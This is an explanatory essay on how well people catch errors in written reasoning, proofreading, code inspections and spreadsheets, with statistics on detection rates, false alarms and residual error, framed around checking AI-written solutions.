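# How well people catch errors in written reasoning, and what would make AI output checkable

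## What does it mean to catch an error, and how is it measured?

Error detection in written work means noticing mistakes when reading a finished text. Editors do it with manuscripts, programmers with one another's code, auditors with spreadsheets, referees with research papers and mathematicians with proofs. Psychologists and software engineers have studied for decades how well people do it, often by giving readers a text whose errors the experimenters already know and counting how many the readers report. This research has a new use now that language models, the AI systems that generate text, can write a long solution to a problem in seconds, often with a chain of thought (step-by-step reasoning before or alongside the answer). Someone then has to decide whether to believe the solution.

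A checker is a person who reads a text to judge whether it is correct. Checkers' measured performance depends a good deal on their task and how the experimenter scores it, so the published figures make little sense without knowing both.

### Judging, finding and localizing

The simplest task is to judge a whole text right or wrong. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed 75 people a language model's solutions to grade-school maths problems and gave them 45 seconds per solution to say whether it was correct. Participants didn't have to point to the mistake, so they could reject a wrong solution on a guess or a vague feeling that something was off and still be scored as correct.

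Finding is the harder job of listing every error in a text. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes an experiment in which a journal gave 607 peer reviewers clinical trial reports that each contained nine deliberately inserted major errors. The reviewers found 2.6 on average, or 29%. But a reviewer who finds two or three major errors has ample reason to reject the paper, and so could still have judged every paper correctly despite missing the rest. Finding also needs a separate count of false complaints, since a reader may object to any number of things that are fine. *Extracolonic Findings*, a study of observers reading low-dose CT scans, measures both the share of real abnormalities that an observer marks and the average number of false marks per scan, which has no upper limit.

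Localizing means naming the step or line where an error lies. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured both judging and localizing in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*. Their 125 undergraduates each read ten step-by-step solutions to school maths problems, called each one right or wrong, and for the wrong ones named the faulty step. Among those who read the reasoning as plain text, 73.5% of the verdicts were right, and accuracy at naming the faulty step was 66.1%. Some of them seem to have rejected a solution without seeing what was wrong with it, though it is uncertain how many, because the first figure also counts verdicts on correct solutions. Radiology has the same distinction. *Comparing Radiologists' and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms* reports "case sensitivity",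 the share of cancer cases that a reader rates as suspicious, separately from "location sensitivity", the share of lesions that the reader marks in the right place. A radiologist who marks a harmless spot as suspicious and misses a real tumour elsewhere in the image still gets credit for the case, but not for the location.

### One hundred solutions

Suppose a language model writes 100 solutions and 20 of them are wrong. A checker reads them all and flags 20 as wrong, but not quite the same 20.

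| | Flagged as wrong | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Right solutions | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Error prevalence is the share of texts that are wrong, here 20%. The detection rate is the share of wrong texts that the checker flags, here 12 of 20, or 60%. The false alarm rate is the share of correct texts that the checker flags, here 8 of 80, or 10%. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct, here 84%.

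The checker's accuracy of 84% is only four points higher than the 80% that someone would get by accepting all 100 solutions unread. Anyone who goes on to use the accepted solutions will care most about the residual error rate, which is the share of accepted texts that are wrong. The checker accepted 80 solutions, of which 8 are wrong, so the residual error rate is 10%, compared with 20% if nobody had checked.

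With q for the error prevalence, s for the detection rate and f for the false alarm rate, the general formula is:

residual error rate = q(1 − s) / [q(1 − s) + (1 − q)(1 − f)]

The numerator is the wrong texts that the checker accepts, and the denominator is all the texts it accepts. In the example, the share of accepted solutions that are wrong is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.72) = 10%. If half of the solutions are wrong and the checker performs as before, the share rises to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.45), or about 31%. The share depends on how many solutions were wrong to begin with because the odds that an accepted text is wrong are the original odds multiplied by (1 − s)/(1 − f). For this checker, that factor is 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, so it a little more than halves the odds of error whatever they were before the check. Odds of 1 to 4 become 1 to 9, and even odds become 4 to 9.

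The same arithmetic applies to medical tests, where the share of negative results that are correct is called the *negative predictive value*. *On the probability of lymph node negativity in pN0-staged prostate cancer* gives the formula for it, from Bayes' theorem. One minus that value is the residual error rate. *The Coronavirus Disease 2019 Spatial Care Path* uses the name "rate of false omissions" and calculates the prevalence at which this rate crosses a tolerance the user has chosen. For a tolerance of 5%, the checker in the example reaches the limit when about 10.6% of the solutions are wrong. In the paper's own example, just over half of the patients are infected, so a test with a false alarm rate of 2.5% must detect at least 95% of infections to keep the rate of false omissions within 5%.

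All this assumes that s and f stay fixed as q changes. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* considers this assumption safe enough for medical tests, but acknowledges that the rates may vary with prevalence in practice. The assumption is less safe for people, who may well read differently once they stop expecting to find errors.

A checker's accuracy depends on the share of solutions that are wrong, even if the checker's behavior stays the same. The checker who scored 84% above would score 75% on a set with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. Kirchner and colleagues used a balanced set like this, so a person who gave the same answer every time would score 50%. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, nine of every ten solutions were wrong, so a participant who called everything wrong without reading would have scored 90%. The plain-text readers scored 73.5%, which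 is compatible with a detection rate anywhere from 71%, if they accepted every correct solution, to 82%, if they rejected every correct solution. Their score therefore cannot be compared directly with accuracy on a balanced set.

### Sensitivity and the willingness to say "wrong"

One checker may flag more errors than another because she is better at spotting them or because she flags texts more readily. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to perceptual tasks such as picking out a tone, separates these two explanations. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains the reasoning and gives the formulas. Under this theory, each text a reader checks arouses some degree of suspicion. Wrong texts arouse more on average, but the ranges overlap because some right solutions look odd and some wrong ones look fine. The reader flags a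 text when suspicion passes a certain level, called the criterion. Lowering the criterion increases both detections and false alarms. To detect more errors with fewer false alarms, the reader has to get better at telling wrong texts from right ones.

The measure of that ability is sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(s) − z(f)

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of the normal curve, in standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.6) is about 0.25 and z(0.1) is about −1.28. The checker in the example has a d′ of about 1.5; a d′ of 0 would mean she could not tell wrong solutions from right ones. Her criterion, c = −[z(s) + z(f)]/2, is about 0.5, and a positive value means she is reluctant to say "wrong".

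Suppose she drops this reluctance, so that c is 0, and her d′ stays the same. She would then flag 78% of the wrong solutions and 22% of the right ones. On the original hundred, her accuracy would fall to 78%, worse than accepting everything unread, but the residual error rate would also fall, from 10% to just under 7%. Which criterion is better depends on how much harm a wrongly accepted solution does compared with a wrongly rejected one. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* describes the criterion as flexible, because observers can adjust it to the payoffs for hits and false alarms.

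In the 1940s, radiologists learned that different specialists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, this was disturbing and unexplained until differing criteria turned out to be partly responsible. The remedy was to review all the images with a low criterion, then re-examine the positive ones with a high criterion.

An experiment on AI reasoning shows why the false alarm rate has to be reported with the detection rate. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) had 800 people each read one AI-written explanation of a moral judgment about an image and a short scenario, and asked whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. Readers flagged 69.0% of the explanations that contained a contradiction, 66.3% of those with an invented detail and 39.4% of those that left out a needed step. They also flagged 15.5% of the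 explanations that had no error. These rates give a d′ of about 1.5 for contradictions, 1.4 for invented details and 0.75 for omissions. If a fifth of all explanations had a step missing, and readers accepted whatever they did not flag, about 15% of the accepted explanations would still have a step missing. If a fifth contained a contradiction instead, about 8% of the accepted explanations would still contain one.

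Stanislaw and Todorov point out that d′ is unaffected by the criterion only if suspicion is normally distributed, with the same spread, for both kinds of text. Experimenters cannot test that from yes-or-no verdicts; they need graded answers, such as confidence ratings. Each student in the study by Zhou and colleagues judged only one correct solution, so a student's false alarm rate had to be 0% or 100%. Because z is infinite at both values, an individual d′ cannot be calculated without a correction. The study's set of solutions also included so many wrong ones that a page layout could have raised accuracy just by making readers more suspicious. The separate score for localizing partly guards against this, since being more suspicious does not by itself help readers find the faulty step.

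### Why experimenters plant errors

Calculating a detection rate requires the total number of errors, which nobody knows in ordinary work. If five reviewers report eleven mistakes in a document, the total might be twelve or forty. Padberg, in *Empirical Interval Estimates for the Defect Content After an Inspection*, describes two ways to get a total in software inspection, the organised reading of documents and code to find defects. A company can wait and add the defects found during later development and maintenance, or it can estimate the total from the overlap between readers. In the simplest version, suppose one reader finds 10 errors, another finds 12, and 6 are the same. The second reader caught 6 of the first one's 10, which suggests that the second reader's 12 are about 60% of all the errors, so there are about 20 in total. Padberg cites several studies that judged such estimates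 too unreliable for practical use and found that they tend to be too low, which makes the detection rate look higher than it is.

When experimenters plant errors in a text, they know how many there are to find. Padberg's own data come from two experiments with software professionals from a NASA laboratory, who had about two hours to read specifications containing between 15 and 30 planted defects. In one run, six people read a 17-page specification for a cash machine, and each found between 6 and 13 of its 30 defects.

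Planting errors also lets researchers control which kinds appear. Zhou and colleagues used fifty examples from each of nine categories, ranging from calculation slips to missing steps, so that they could compare the categories. Park and colleagues edited a single error into each of a set of clean explanations, so little else could explain differences in how people responded. Two annotators confirmed the intended error in 95.8% of the edited explanations, and 3.3% contained a second, unintended error, so the answer key was still slightly inaccurate. Whether people catch planted errors at the same rate as errors that authors make naturally is a separate question.

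### Why the rates do not average

*What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) compares error detection rates from several fields. Proofreaders detect 81% of simple spelling errors and 66% of more complex ones, people inspecting spreadsheets find about 60% of errors, and individual code inspectors find 20% to 40%. Averaging these rates would not give a meaningful human detection rate, because the mean would not describe performance on any actual task.

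Detection rates are safest to compare within one experiment, where the texts, the time limit and the scoring stay the same and only one condition changes. Errors vary in difficulty, even within a single study. Panko cites an experiment in which experienced spreadsheet developers looked for 14 errors. Three of the errors had detection rates below 10%, and half had rates below 40%. Leaving out the three hardest would have raised the average with no change in the readers. Time also varies, from 45 seconds for a school maths solution to two hours for a specification. Scoring matters because a 60% detection rate on right-or-wrong verdicts is no better than guessing if the false alarm rate is also 60%, whereas locating 60% of the errors in a long document takes some skill. Scores also differ between individuals and teams. The six readers of the cash machine specification each found 20% to 43% of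 the defects, and together they found 77%.

Legibility is the quality of being written so that a given reader can follow a text and would notice its errors. It depends on both the text and the reader. A proof that a specialist checks in a minute may be impossible for a student to follow. Researchers have therefore measured legibility for different kinds of reader. The experiment by Kirchner and colleagues used hurried people, and Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito used weaker language models in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026). *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) defines the reader as a human with the language abilities of the user who asked the question, and counts even confused reasoning as legible if that person can follow it.

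## How many errors do people find when they proofread?

Proofreading is one of the simplest kinds of checking because the reader usually knows what correct text looks like, but people still miss many errors. Shafto (2015), in *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults*, gave four printed passages of about 350 words each to 24 people aged 18 to 24 and 24 people aged 64 to 79. Each passage contained 24 planted errors, eight each in spelling, grammar and meaning. The spelling errors were slips like "graeter", and the grammar errors included verbs that didn't agree with their subjects. For the meaning errors, Shafto replaced a word or swapped two words so that the sentence no longer made sense. In one passage, masses of ice slide down a mountain because the snow is "never" building up. Participants had seven minutes per passage, compared with a minute and a half in an earlier study of young adults,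 so they were not short of time.

In the two passages that didn't show where the errors were, participants found and corrected 76% of the spelling errors, 63% of the grammar errors and 39% of the meaning errors. Young adults scored 66% overall and older adults 53%. The older adults did about as well as the younger ones on spelling but worse on grammar and meaning. People with larger vocabularies did better, but daily hours spent reading or writing made no significant difference. Shafto reports no false alarm rate, but participants also had to write in the correction, so marking words at random would have gained them little.

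A low score could mean that readers didn't notice an error or that they noticed it but couldn't fix it. To separate the two, Shafto printed the errors in the other two passages in bold italics. Overall accuracy rose from 59% to 83%. It rose by 37 percentage points for meaning errors, to about 76%, by 19 points for grammar, to about 82%, and by 16 points for spelling, to about 92%. The gap between spelling and meaning errors shrank from 37 points to 16, so more than half of it came from the difficulty of finding meaning errors. Participants missed 39% of unmarked errors but gave a wrong correction for only 7% of marked ones.

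### How much the rates vary

Shafto's 76% detection rate for spelling errors lies between Panko's rates of 81% for simple spelling errors and 66% for complex ones. Panko's figures summarise the proofreading studies collected on his website about human error. They cover only spelling, and he doesn't break them down by study, so they are best read as a rough range. He adds that detection falls sharply for longer words and more complex material.

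Instructions also affect how many errors people find. In *Lexical Stress and Linguistic Predictability Influence Proofreading Behavior*, Harris and Perfetti (2016) gave three groups of psychology students different instructions for reading a 14-page biography of Al Gore. The biography contained 40 misspelled words, ten repeated words ("but but") and ten missing words.

| What the students were told to do | Misspellings found | Repeated words found | Missing words found |
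|---|---|---|---|
| Find errors and understand the text | 83% | 48% | 52% |
| Find errors | 84% | 54% | 57% |
| Understand the text, and circle any errors they happened to notice | 71% | 31% | 34% |

False alarms were rare, at two or three per student over the whole biography. The rates in the bottom row are probably too high, because Harris and Perfetti left out the 14 of that group's 63 students who circled nothing.

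Students who were looking for errors missed about half of the repeated words, even though spotting a repeated word doesn't require understanding the sentence. Eye movements may explain this. Burgoyne (2019), in *Automaticity as a Hidden Cost of Expertise*, reviews studies in which proficient readers skipped up to a third of the words on a page. In one, readers looked directly at 83% of nouns, verbs and other content words but only 38% of function words such as articles and conjunctions. The difference disappeared when other researchers compared words of equal length and frequency, so readers seem to skip words because they are short and common, as a second "but" is.

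In *Not all grammar errors are equally noticed*, Søby, Ishkhanyan and Kristensen (2023) had 211 Danish high school students skim two texts and underline the errors, which were of kinds that Danish students or learners of Danish make. The students found 54% of the errors overall. They caught 71% of the word order errors, 59% of the wrong verb forms and 55% of the gender mismatches, but only 33% of the misspellings. The researchers warn against comparing these categories directly, because the errors also differed in other ways, such as their position in the text. The misspellings were probably hard to notice partly because they included missing silent letters and wrongly split compound words, many of which sound the same as the correct form. Students also often make spelling errors themselves, and a reader who isn't sure how to spell a word is unlikely to notice when someone else misspells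 it. In a set of 71 exam essays, the researchers counted 1,099 spelling errors and only ten word order errors of the kind they tested.

### Why readers miss errors of meaning

Readers can spot a misspelling like "graeter" from the word alone, and practised readers recognise words automatically, but to spot an error of meaning they have to combine several words or sentences. For example, a sentence about snow that never builds up is grammatical, and the reader has to connect it with the sliding ice to see the problem. Shafto cites experiments in which background noise impaired the detection of errors that depend on context but did not affect the detection of misspellings, which suggests that finding contextual errors takes more attention. She also cites work by Zabrucky and colleagues, who found that older adults were as good as young ones at noticing surface errors and statements that clash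 with general knowledge. The older adults were worse at noticing inconsistencies within a text, especially when the conflicting statements were not next to each other.

Even spelling errors are harder to catch in words that readers expect. Harris and Perfetti placed the same misspelled words in contexts that made them easy or hard to predict. Students reading for both errors and content caught about 80% of the misspellings in predictable words and 86% of those in unpredictable ones. For example, slightly fewer students noticed "systim" after "solar" than after "cosmos". Readers apparently look less carefully at words they expect.

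Expectation can have a much larger effect when the error is one of meaning. Many people answer "two" when asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", even though they know that the man in the story was Noah. Psychologists call this a semantic illusion. Erickson and Mattson documented it in 1981, and *Moses and the Ark* (Büttner, 2002) tabulates their results along with those of later studies. In Erickson and Mattson's first experiment, which used only four questions, people fell for the illusion 52% of the time. The rate was 27% in a second experiment, which turned the questions into statements to judge true or false, and 36% in a third, which used questions again. The researchers checked whether participants knew the relevant facts, so ignorance doesn't explain the result.

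Later researchers found out more about when the illusion occurs:

- The wrong word has to fit. In a Dutch experiment by van Oostendorp and de Mul, people accepted 29% of false statements when the wrong term was closely related to the right one, and 16% when it was less closely related.
- Emphasis helps. Brédart and Modolo used sentences that began with "It was", a construction that draws attention to the word that follows. People missed the wrong term 9% of the time when it stood in that position and 34% of the time when another word did.
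- Care helps as well. Van Jaarsveld and colleagues got an illusion rate of 18% when their instructions stressed accuracy, against 33% when they gave speed and accuracy equal weight.
- Revising the facts hardly helps. Reder and Kusbit had people study the correct facts just before the test. This made them faster and more accurate at answering questions in general, but they still fell for 31% of the distorted ones, compared with 35% without the preparation.

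Reder and Kusbit's result is the most relevant to checking a text, because their participants had the right fact fresh in memory and still often failed to compare it with the words in front of them. Barton and Sanford found a similar failure with a contradiction that readers can spot without outside knowledge. They had people read a short passage and then asked where "the surviving dead" should be buried, and only 23% noticed anything wrong. In another of their experiments, people were much more likely to object to burying survivors of a bicycle crash than survivors of a plane crash, presumably because a plane crash already brings deaths and funerals to mind.

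Some apparent improvements in detection may just reflect greater suspicion. *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions* describes two experiments in which a hard-to-read font made people more likely to notice misleading questions like the one about Moses. But people reading that font also answered fewer undistorted questions correctly. Büttner notes the same problem in a study by Kamas, Reder and Ayers, where people caught 62% of distorted questions when that was their only task and 40% when they also had to answer the questions. Part of the difference seems to come from people being more willing to call a question distorted, rather than better at telling which questions are.

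Readers may also be unaware that they have missed anything. Markman (1979) studied schoolchildren who overlooked contradictions in a text yet believed they had understood it. Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982) studied the same problem in adults and called it the "illusion of knowing". Readers can also understand a text and still miss errors in it. Harris and Perfetti's students who read mainly for content answered 88% of some simple comprehension questions correctly but marked only about a third of the missing words. According to Panko, people who check their own work remember the errors they fixed but don't know how many are left, so finding errors can make them overconfident.

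### Does it help to know the text already?

The evidence is mixed on whether errors are harder to catch in a familiar text, where readers may see what they expect. Burgoyne describes a 1983 experiment in which Levy had people read correct versions of short passages several times before they proofread versions with errors. They worked faster and found about 10% more errors than people who were new to the passages. All the errors were non-words such as "ahout", so the readers might have been scanning for odd-looking strings of letters. But Levy and colleagues later found the same benefit with real words in the wrong place, such as "sale" for "sail". People who already understand a passage may have more attention to spare for the details, and can also compare each sentence with what they read before.

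But in an experiment that Harris and Perfetti describe, other researchers found that people became less likely to detect errors as the text became more familiar. Participants in that experiment studied whole essays but then proofread only separate sentences from them, whereas Levy's participants saw the complete text both times. How people become familiar with a text may also matter. In other studies that Harris and Perfetti cite, people noticed more misspellings in a passage if they had previously typed it out, but not if they had used its content to write their own essay.

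In *The Generation Effect in Reading and Proofreading*, Daneman and Stainton (1993) had students write for 30 minutes about student life. Twenty minutes later, some students proofread their own essay with errors added, and others proofread someone else's. Students found fewer errors in their own essays than in unfamiliar ones. They did best on another student's essay when they had first read a correct version of it. According to Burgoyne, they found 20% fewer errors in their own essays than in the essays they had read beforehand. The disadvantage disappeared after two weeks, so Daneman and Stainton attributed it to extreme familiarity rather than authorship itself.

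Burgoyne failed to reproduce the effect with 63 students. Students who checked their own essays about 20 minutes after writing them found 89% of the errors, and students who checked someone else's found 83%, a difference just short of statistical significance. For errors that were real words, the difference was significant, at 89% to 80%. Eye tracking showed that students checking their own essays looked at fewer points in the text and made longer jumps between them, as one would expect of people relying on memory, but they did not miss more errors as a result.

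The common advice that authors are bad at proofreading their own work thus has weaker support than its popularity suggests. These experiments also didn't test how well authors catch errors they believed were correct when they wrote them, which is the hardest part of the job. Daneman and Stainton added errors to the students' essays, and Burgoyne first corrected the students' own mistakes and then had a computer program plant 20 new ones. The students were looking for changes to sentences that they had written correctly or that someone had corrected for them, so remembering what they meant could help. Memory is much less useful to an author who was mistaken, because the wrong claim on the page is what she meant to write.

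### From proofreading to reasoning

Errors of logic are more like Shafto's meaning errors than like misspellings. Suppose the third line of a solution shows that *x* equals *y*, and the ninth line divides both sides of an equation by *x* − *y*. The ninth line looks like ordinary algebra. To see that it divides by zero, the reader has to remember the third line and connect the two. A reader who knows that division by zero is forbidden can still miss the error, just as people who know that Noah built the ark can miss the error when a question names Moses instead.

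Shafto's 39% is still a poor estimate of how many logical errors people would find. They might find more errors in a calculation because they can redo it, which a proofreader can rarely do with a sentence. But a wrong step in an argument may look plausible, whereas Shafto's meaning errors often turned a sentence into nonsense. The detection rate also depends on the kind of logical error. Readers in the experiment by Park and colleagues noticed contradictions far more often than missing steps. Similarly, Harris and Perfetti's students found far fewer missing words than misspelled ones. Readers can easily fill a gap with what they expect to be there, and may do so without noticing.

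## How many defects do people find in code and spreadsheets?

Code and spreadsheets are closer to written reasoning than ordinary prose is. A formula can look fine on its own and still be wrong because of another cell, so a checker has to work out what the whole program or spreadsheet does and compare that with what it is supposed to do. Programmers usually call the errors defects or faults. They learn more than proofreaders do about the errors that readers miss, because a missed defect often shows up later, when someone runs the program.

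### How a Fagan inspection works

Michael Fagan, an engineer at IBM, developed the best-known method of inspecting code in the early 1970s. He had come from hardware, where an error discovered after production began meant scrapping the parts, so his teams examined designs closely beforehand. Fagan, in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976), described a similar routine for software. An IBM manual, *Inspections in Application Development* (1978), divides it into six steps:

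1. Planning: a moderator, preferably a programmer from an unrelated project, schedules the sessions. The rest of the team is usually the program's designer, its coder and a tester.
2. Overview: the team learns what the program is for and how it works. Fagan thought a team could skip this step for code if it had already inspected the design.
3. Preparation: each member studies the material alone, along with lists of the errors that recent inspections found most often.
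4. Meeting: one member, usually the coder, goes through the material and paraphrases it, covering every piece of logic and every branch at least once. The others interrupt when they see an error. The moderator writes it down and classifies it, and the team moves on without looking for a solution.
5. Rework: the author fixes the errors.
6. Follow-up: the moderator checks that the author has dealt with every issue. If more than 5% of the material has changed, the team inspects all of it again.

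The ban on discussing solutions is meant to keep the meeting focused on finding defects. Fagan recalls in *A History of Software Inspections* (2002) that adding even one more aim made teams significantly worse at finding them, though he gives no figures. NASA still recommends inspections or peer reviews for all software that affects safety or mission success.

Fagan's 1976 paper describes a program of 4,439 statements that two programmers wrote at the insurer Aetna. Teams of three to five people inspected first the design and then the code, and found 38 errors per thousand statements in total. Testing found another 8 per thousand, and nobody found any more in the acceptance test or the first six months of use. Inspection therefore caught 82% of the known errors, or about 170 out of 200. In a systems programming project that the paper also reports, inspection caught about two thirds. Fagan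 was promoting his own method, and he warns that IBM's results depended on many factors and might not hold elsewhere.

### Why teams and single readers score so differently

According to Panko's 2016 review, team inspections typically find 60% to 80% of the defects in code, while one person working alone finds 20% to 40%. The two figures differ in how many people read the code, and often also in how researchers determined the total number of defects.

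If four people each have a 20% chance of noticing any given defect, and their chances are independent, they will find 59% of the defects between them. If each has a 40% chance, they will find 87%. Real teams gain less because readers tend to miss the same defects, the ones that are hard for everyone to notice. But the gain can still be large, as it was for Padberg's readers of the cash machine specification.

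The total matters just as much, because a company can count only the defects that someone eventually notices, while researchers who plant defects know how many there are. If a program has 100 defects, and an inspection finds 50 and testing and use reveal another 20, the company will calculate that its inspection caught 50 of 70, or 71%, when the true detection rate was 50%. Fagan's 82% has this weakness and also combines the results of two inspections.

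Even the range for single readers is rough. *Thinking is Bad* (Panko, 2008) put it at 40% to 60% for software, about the same as for spreadsheets. The 2016 review gives a lower range and lists seven studies for it, which makes it easier to trace, but those studies used different programs and different defects.

### Is reading code better than running it?

A programmer can also look for defects by running the program and checking its output. Basili and Selby (1985) compared the two approaches in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, which was published in a journal in 1987. Their participants were 32 professional programmers from NASA and the Computer Sciences Corporation and 42 advanced students at the University of Maryland. The study used four small programs with 34 faults in all, at least 19 of which the original programmers had introduced during development.

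Each participant checked three programs, with a different method for each:

- In code reading, participants did not run the program. They worked out what each small part did, combined these into a description of the whole, and compared the result with the specification.
- In functional testing, they chose inputs on the basis of the specification, ran the program and looked for wrong results.
- In structural testing, they read the code and chose inputs that would make every statement run at least once. Only afterwards did they see the specification and compare it with the output.

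The professionals found the most faults by reading the code, even though it had no comments and most of their experience was with functional testing. Their detection rate was 16 percentage points higher with reading than the average for the two kinds of testing, and they found about 1.5 more faults per hour. One group of students did equally well with reading and functional testing and worse with structural testing, and the other group did about equally well with all three.

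People who run a program also need to check its output carefully. Participants who used the two testing methods reported only 70% of the faults visible in their own output, even though they had already found inputs that made the program fail.

Across all participants, years of professional experience correlated only weakly with the number of faults found (r = 0.22). The most senior professionals found a higher percentage of the faults than the most junior ones, but not significantly more than those in the middle. In a spreadsheet study by Galletta and colleagues, which Panko cites, more experienced participants finished sooner but found no more errors.

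### Does a bigger team find more?

In *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) used a live project to test the effect of team size. The project was a compiler that Lucent Technologies was building for the software in its telephone switches. For 18 months, the researchers randomly assigned each new piece of code, about 300 lines on average, to a team of one, two or four reviewers drawn at random from a pool of 11 experienced developers. Some pieces went to two teams, and in some of those cases the code's author had to fix the defects from the first inspection before the second. The experiment covered 88 inspections.

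Two reviewers found more defects than one, but four found no more than two. Splitting four reviewers into two pairs didn't help.

This is puzzling because the reviewers rarely found the same defects, so adding reviewers should have raised the total. In the typical team of two or four, no defect appeared on more than one member's list before the meeting. Porter and colleagues suspect that the meetings were partly responsible, since teams of four rejected a larger share of the issues their members raised, possibly including real defects. The result may also be partly due to chance, because only 13 pieces of code went to a team of four and the number of defects found varied widely from piece to piece.

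The experiment measured defects found per thousand lines and cannot provide a detection rate, because nobody knew how many defects the code contained. The researchers tried to estimate the total from the overlap between reviewers, but that method doesn't work when there is no overlap. Only 13% of the issues that reviewers wrote down while reading alone were real defects. About half required no change, and most of the others concerned style or ease of maintenance, so an author who receives such a list has to do a lot of checking herself.

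Team size explained very little of the variation between inspections. In a follow-up analysis of the same data, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections*, looked for what did explain it. Their statistical model accounts for about half of the variation in the number of defects found:

| Source of variation | Share of variation |
|---|---|
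| Size of the code and the part of the compiler it belonged to | 28% |
| Whether two particular reviewers were on the team | 18% |
| Team size, number of teams, and repairs between inspections | 2% |
| Unexplained | 52% |

These shares come from the sums of squares the researchers reported. The researchers concluded that companies would gain little from rearranging the steps of an inspection and should look for better ways of reading instead.

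The top row of the table may have little to do with how well anyone read the code, because a long or difficult piece probably has more defects to find. It also reflects who wrote the code, since each developer wrote particular parts of the compiler and the researchers couldn't separate the effect of the developer from that of the part. For instance, one developer wrote 17 of the 19 pieces that made up the symbol table, where reviewers found the fewest defects. The row for reviewers is better evidence that people differ in skill, but the researchers picked those two reviewers out of 11 because they made the most difference in this same data, which probably exaggerates their effect. The model's measure of team size grouped the seven inspections by a lone reviewer with 23 in which two people had each read the code separately, so it doesn't overturn the earlier finding that one reviewer found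 fewer defects than two did.

That finding matters for current practice, in which one or two colleagues often read each change on screen. Panko notes that software has largely replaced the inspection meeting, and he cites 2,500 inspections at Cisco that found about 3 errors per hundred lines of code. Such records are plentiful, but they count only the errors reviewers found. To measure what reviewers missed, someone has to plant defects or follow the code long enough to see what goes wrong.

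### Errors in spreadsheets

Experimenters have planted errors in spreadsheets more often. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) asked 60 information systems students to inspect a spreadsheet with eight planted errors, and took steps to stop them from hurrying. Working alone, they found 63% of the errors. They then met in groups of three, and pooling what the members had already found raised the figure to 83%. If the students had missed errors independently of one another, three of them would have found 95%, so they must have tended to miss the same errors.

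A detection rate of about 60% leaves a high risk of error in a long calculation. In Panko's 2016 review, the average error rate was 3.9% of cells, based on 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people built spreadsheets on their own. If a final result depends on 100 such cells, errors occur independently and any error makes the result wrong, the chance of a wrong result is 98%. The chance is still 79% if a checker finds and fixes 60% of the errors, and 49% if a team fixes 83% of them. These numbers are only illustrative, because real errors can cluster or cancel out, but they fit what auditors see in practice. In 85 detailed inspections of spreadsheets that organisations were using, 94% of the spreadsheets had errors.

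Detection rates also vary widely between errors. In an experiment by Anderson (2004), which Panko cites, experienced developers checked a spreadsheet containing 14 errors. Detection rates were below 10% for the three hardest errors, below 40% for half of the errors, and below 60% even for the easiest. The average must therefore have been under 44%, well below the students' 63%. The two experiments used different spreadsheets and different errors, so they don't show that students are better checkers than professionals. Nobody in Anderson's experiment found all 14 errors, and commercial auditing software he tried on the same spreadsheet caught only 27% of them.

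### Why omissions are so hard to find

In *Thinking is Bad*, Panko gives rough detection rates for three kinds of spreadsheet error, drawing on various studies of development and testing:

| Kind of error | Example | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | Typing a wrong number or pointing to the wrong cell | 85% to 99% |
| Formula error | Using the wrong calculation | 40% to 60% |
| Modelling error | Leaving something out or misunderstanding the requirements | About 0% |

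A checker who goes through every cell of a spreadsheet will reach a wrong formula and may notice the mistake. If the author forgot a cost, there is no cell to look at, and every existing formula may be correct. The checker can find the omission only by knowing what the spreadsheet should contain and noticing what is missing. If she has misunderstood the problem in the same way as the author, the spreadsheet will match her expectations. Panko makes the related point that people are especially unlikely to detect an omission that results from misreading the situation.

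Omissions are also common. In one of Panko's experiments, people who built a spreadsheet to estimate the cost of a wall had to allow for crews of two working three eight-hour days. Many forgot to multiply by the number of workers, days or hours, and omissions made up 53% of all errors. Panko blames the wording of the task for this unusually high share. In an experiment with a different task, omissions made up 31% of errors.

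The figure of "about 0%" is too pessimistic as a general rule. About half of the errors that Aetna's inspectors found were errors of logic, and most of those involved something missing. The inspectors were required to have the higher-level design documents in front of them, and Fagan's checklists included questions about missing items, such as whether the program tested every possible value of an input. Basili and Selby's results also suggest that a specification helps. Participants found more omissions by code reading or functional testing, which both began with the specification, than by structural testing, in which they chose inputs from the code alone. In 44% of the cases of structural testing, they found no omissions. This makes sense because inputs chosen to exercise every existing statement may never test for what the programmer forgot.

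Omissions are hard to notice in written arguments too. A reader who has only the argument can check each step against the one before, but she needs her own list of the cases to notice that one is missing. Readers in the experiment by Park and colleagues still flagged 39% of the explanations that left out a needed step, a much higher rate than Panko found for spreadsheets. Perhaps a gap between two neighbouring sentences is easier to see than a missing part of a whole model.

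### Why checkers overestimate how much they have found

Panko's students were overconfident about their results when they inspected the spreadsheet alone. This fits his view that people are aware of the errors they fix but not of the ones they miss. Finding five errors feels much the same whether the spreadsheet contained six or fifteen.

Panko describes a study in which Allwood (1984) observed people solving statistical problems. Many of the errors they missed had raised no suspicion. They caught quite a few others only because they stopped to check their recent work for no particular reason. A checker who looks closely only when something seems wrong will therefore miss many errors.

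Time spent checking can add to developers' confidence. In an unpublished study that Panko mentions, developers often couldn't see how their spreadsheets could contain an error, because they had spent "so much time" testing them. The researchers asked whether this meant 20% to 40% of their working time, roughly what Panko thinks proper testing would take. A typical reply was that spending that much time would be crazy.

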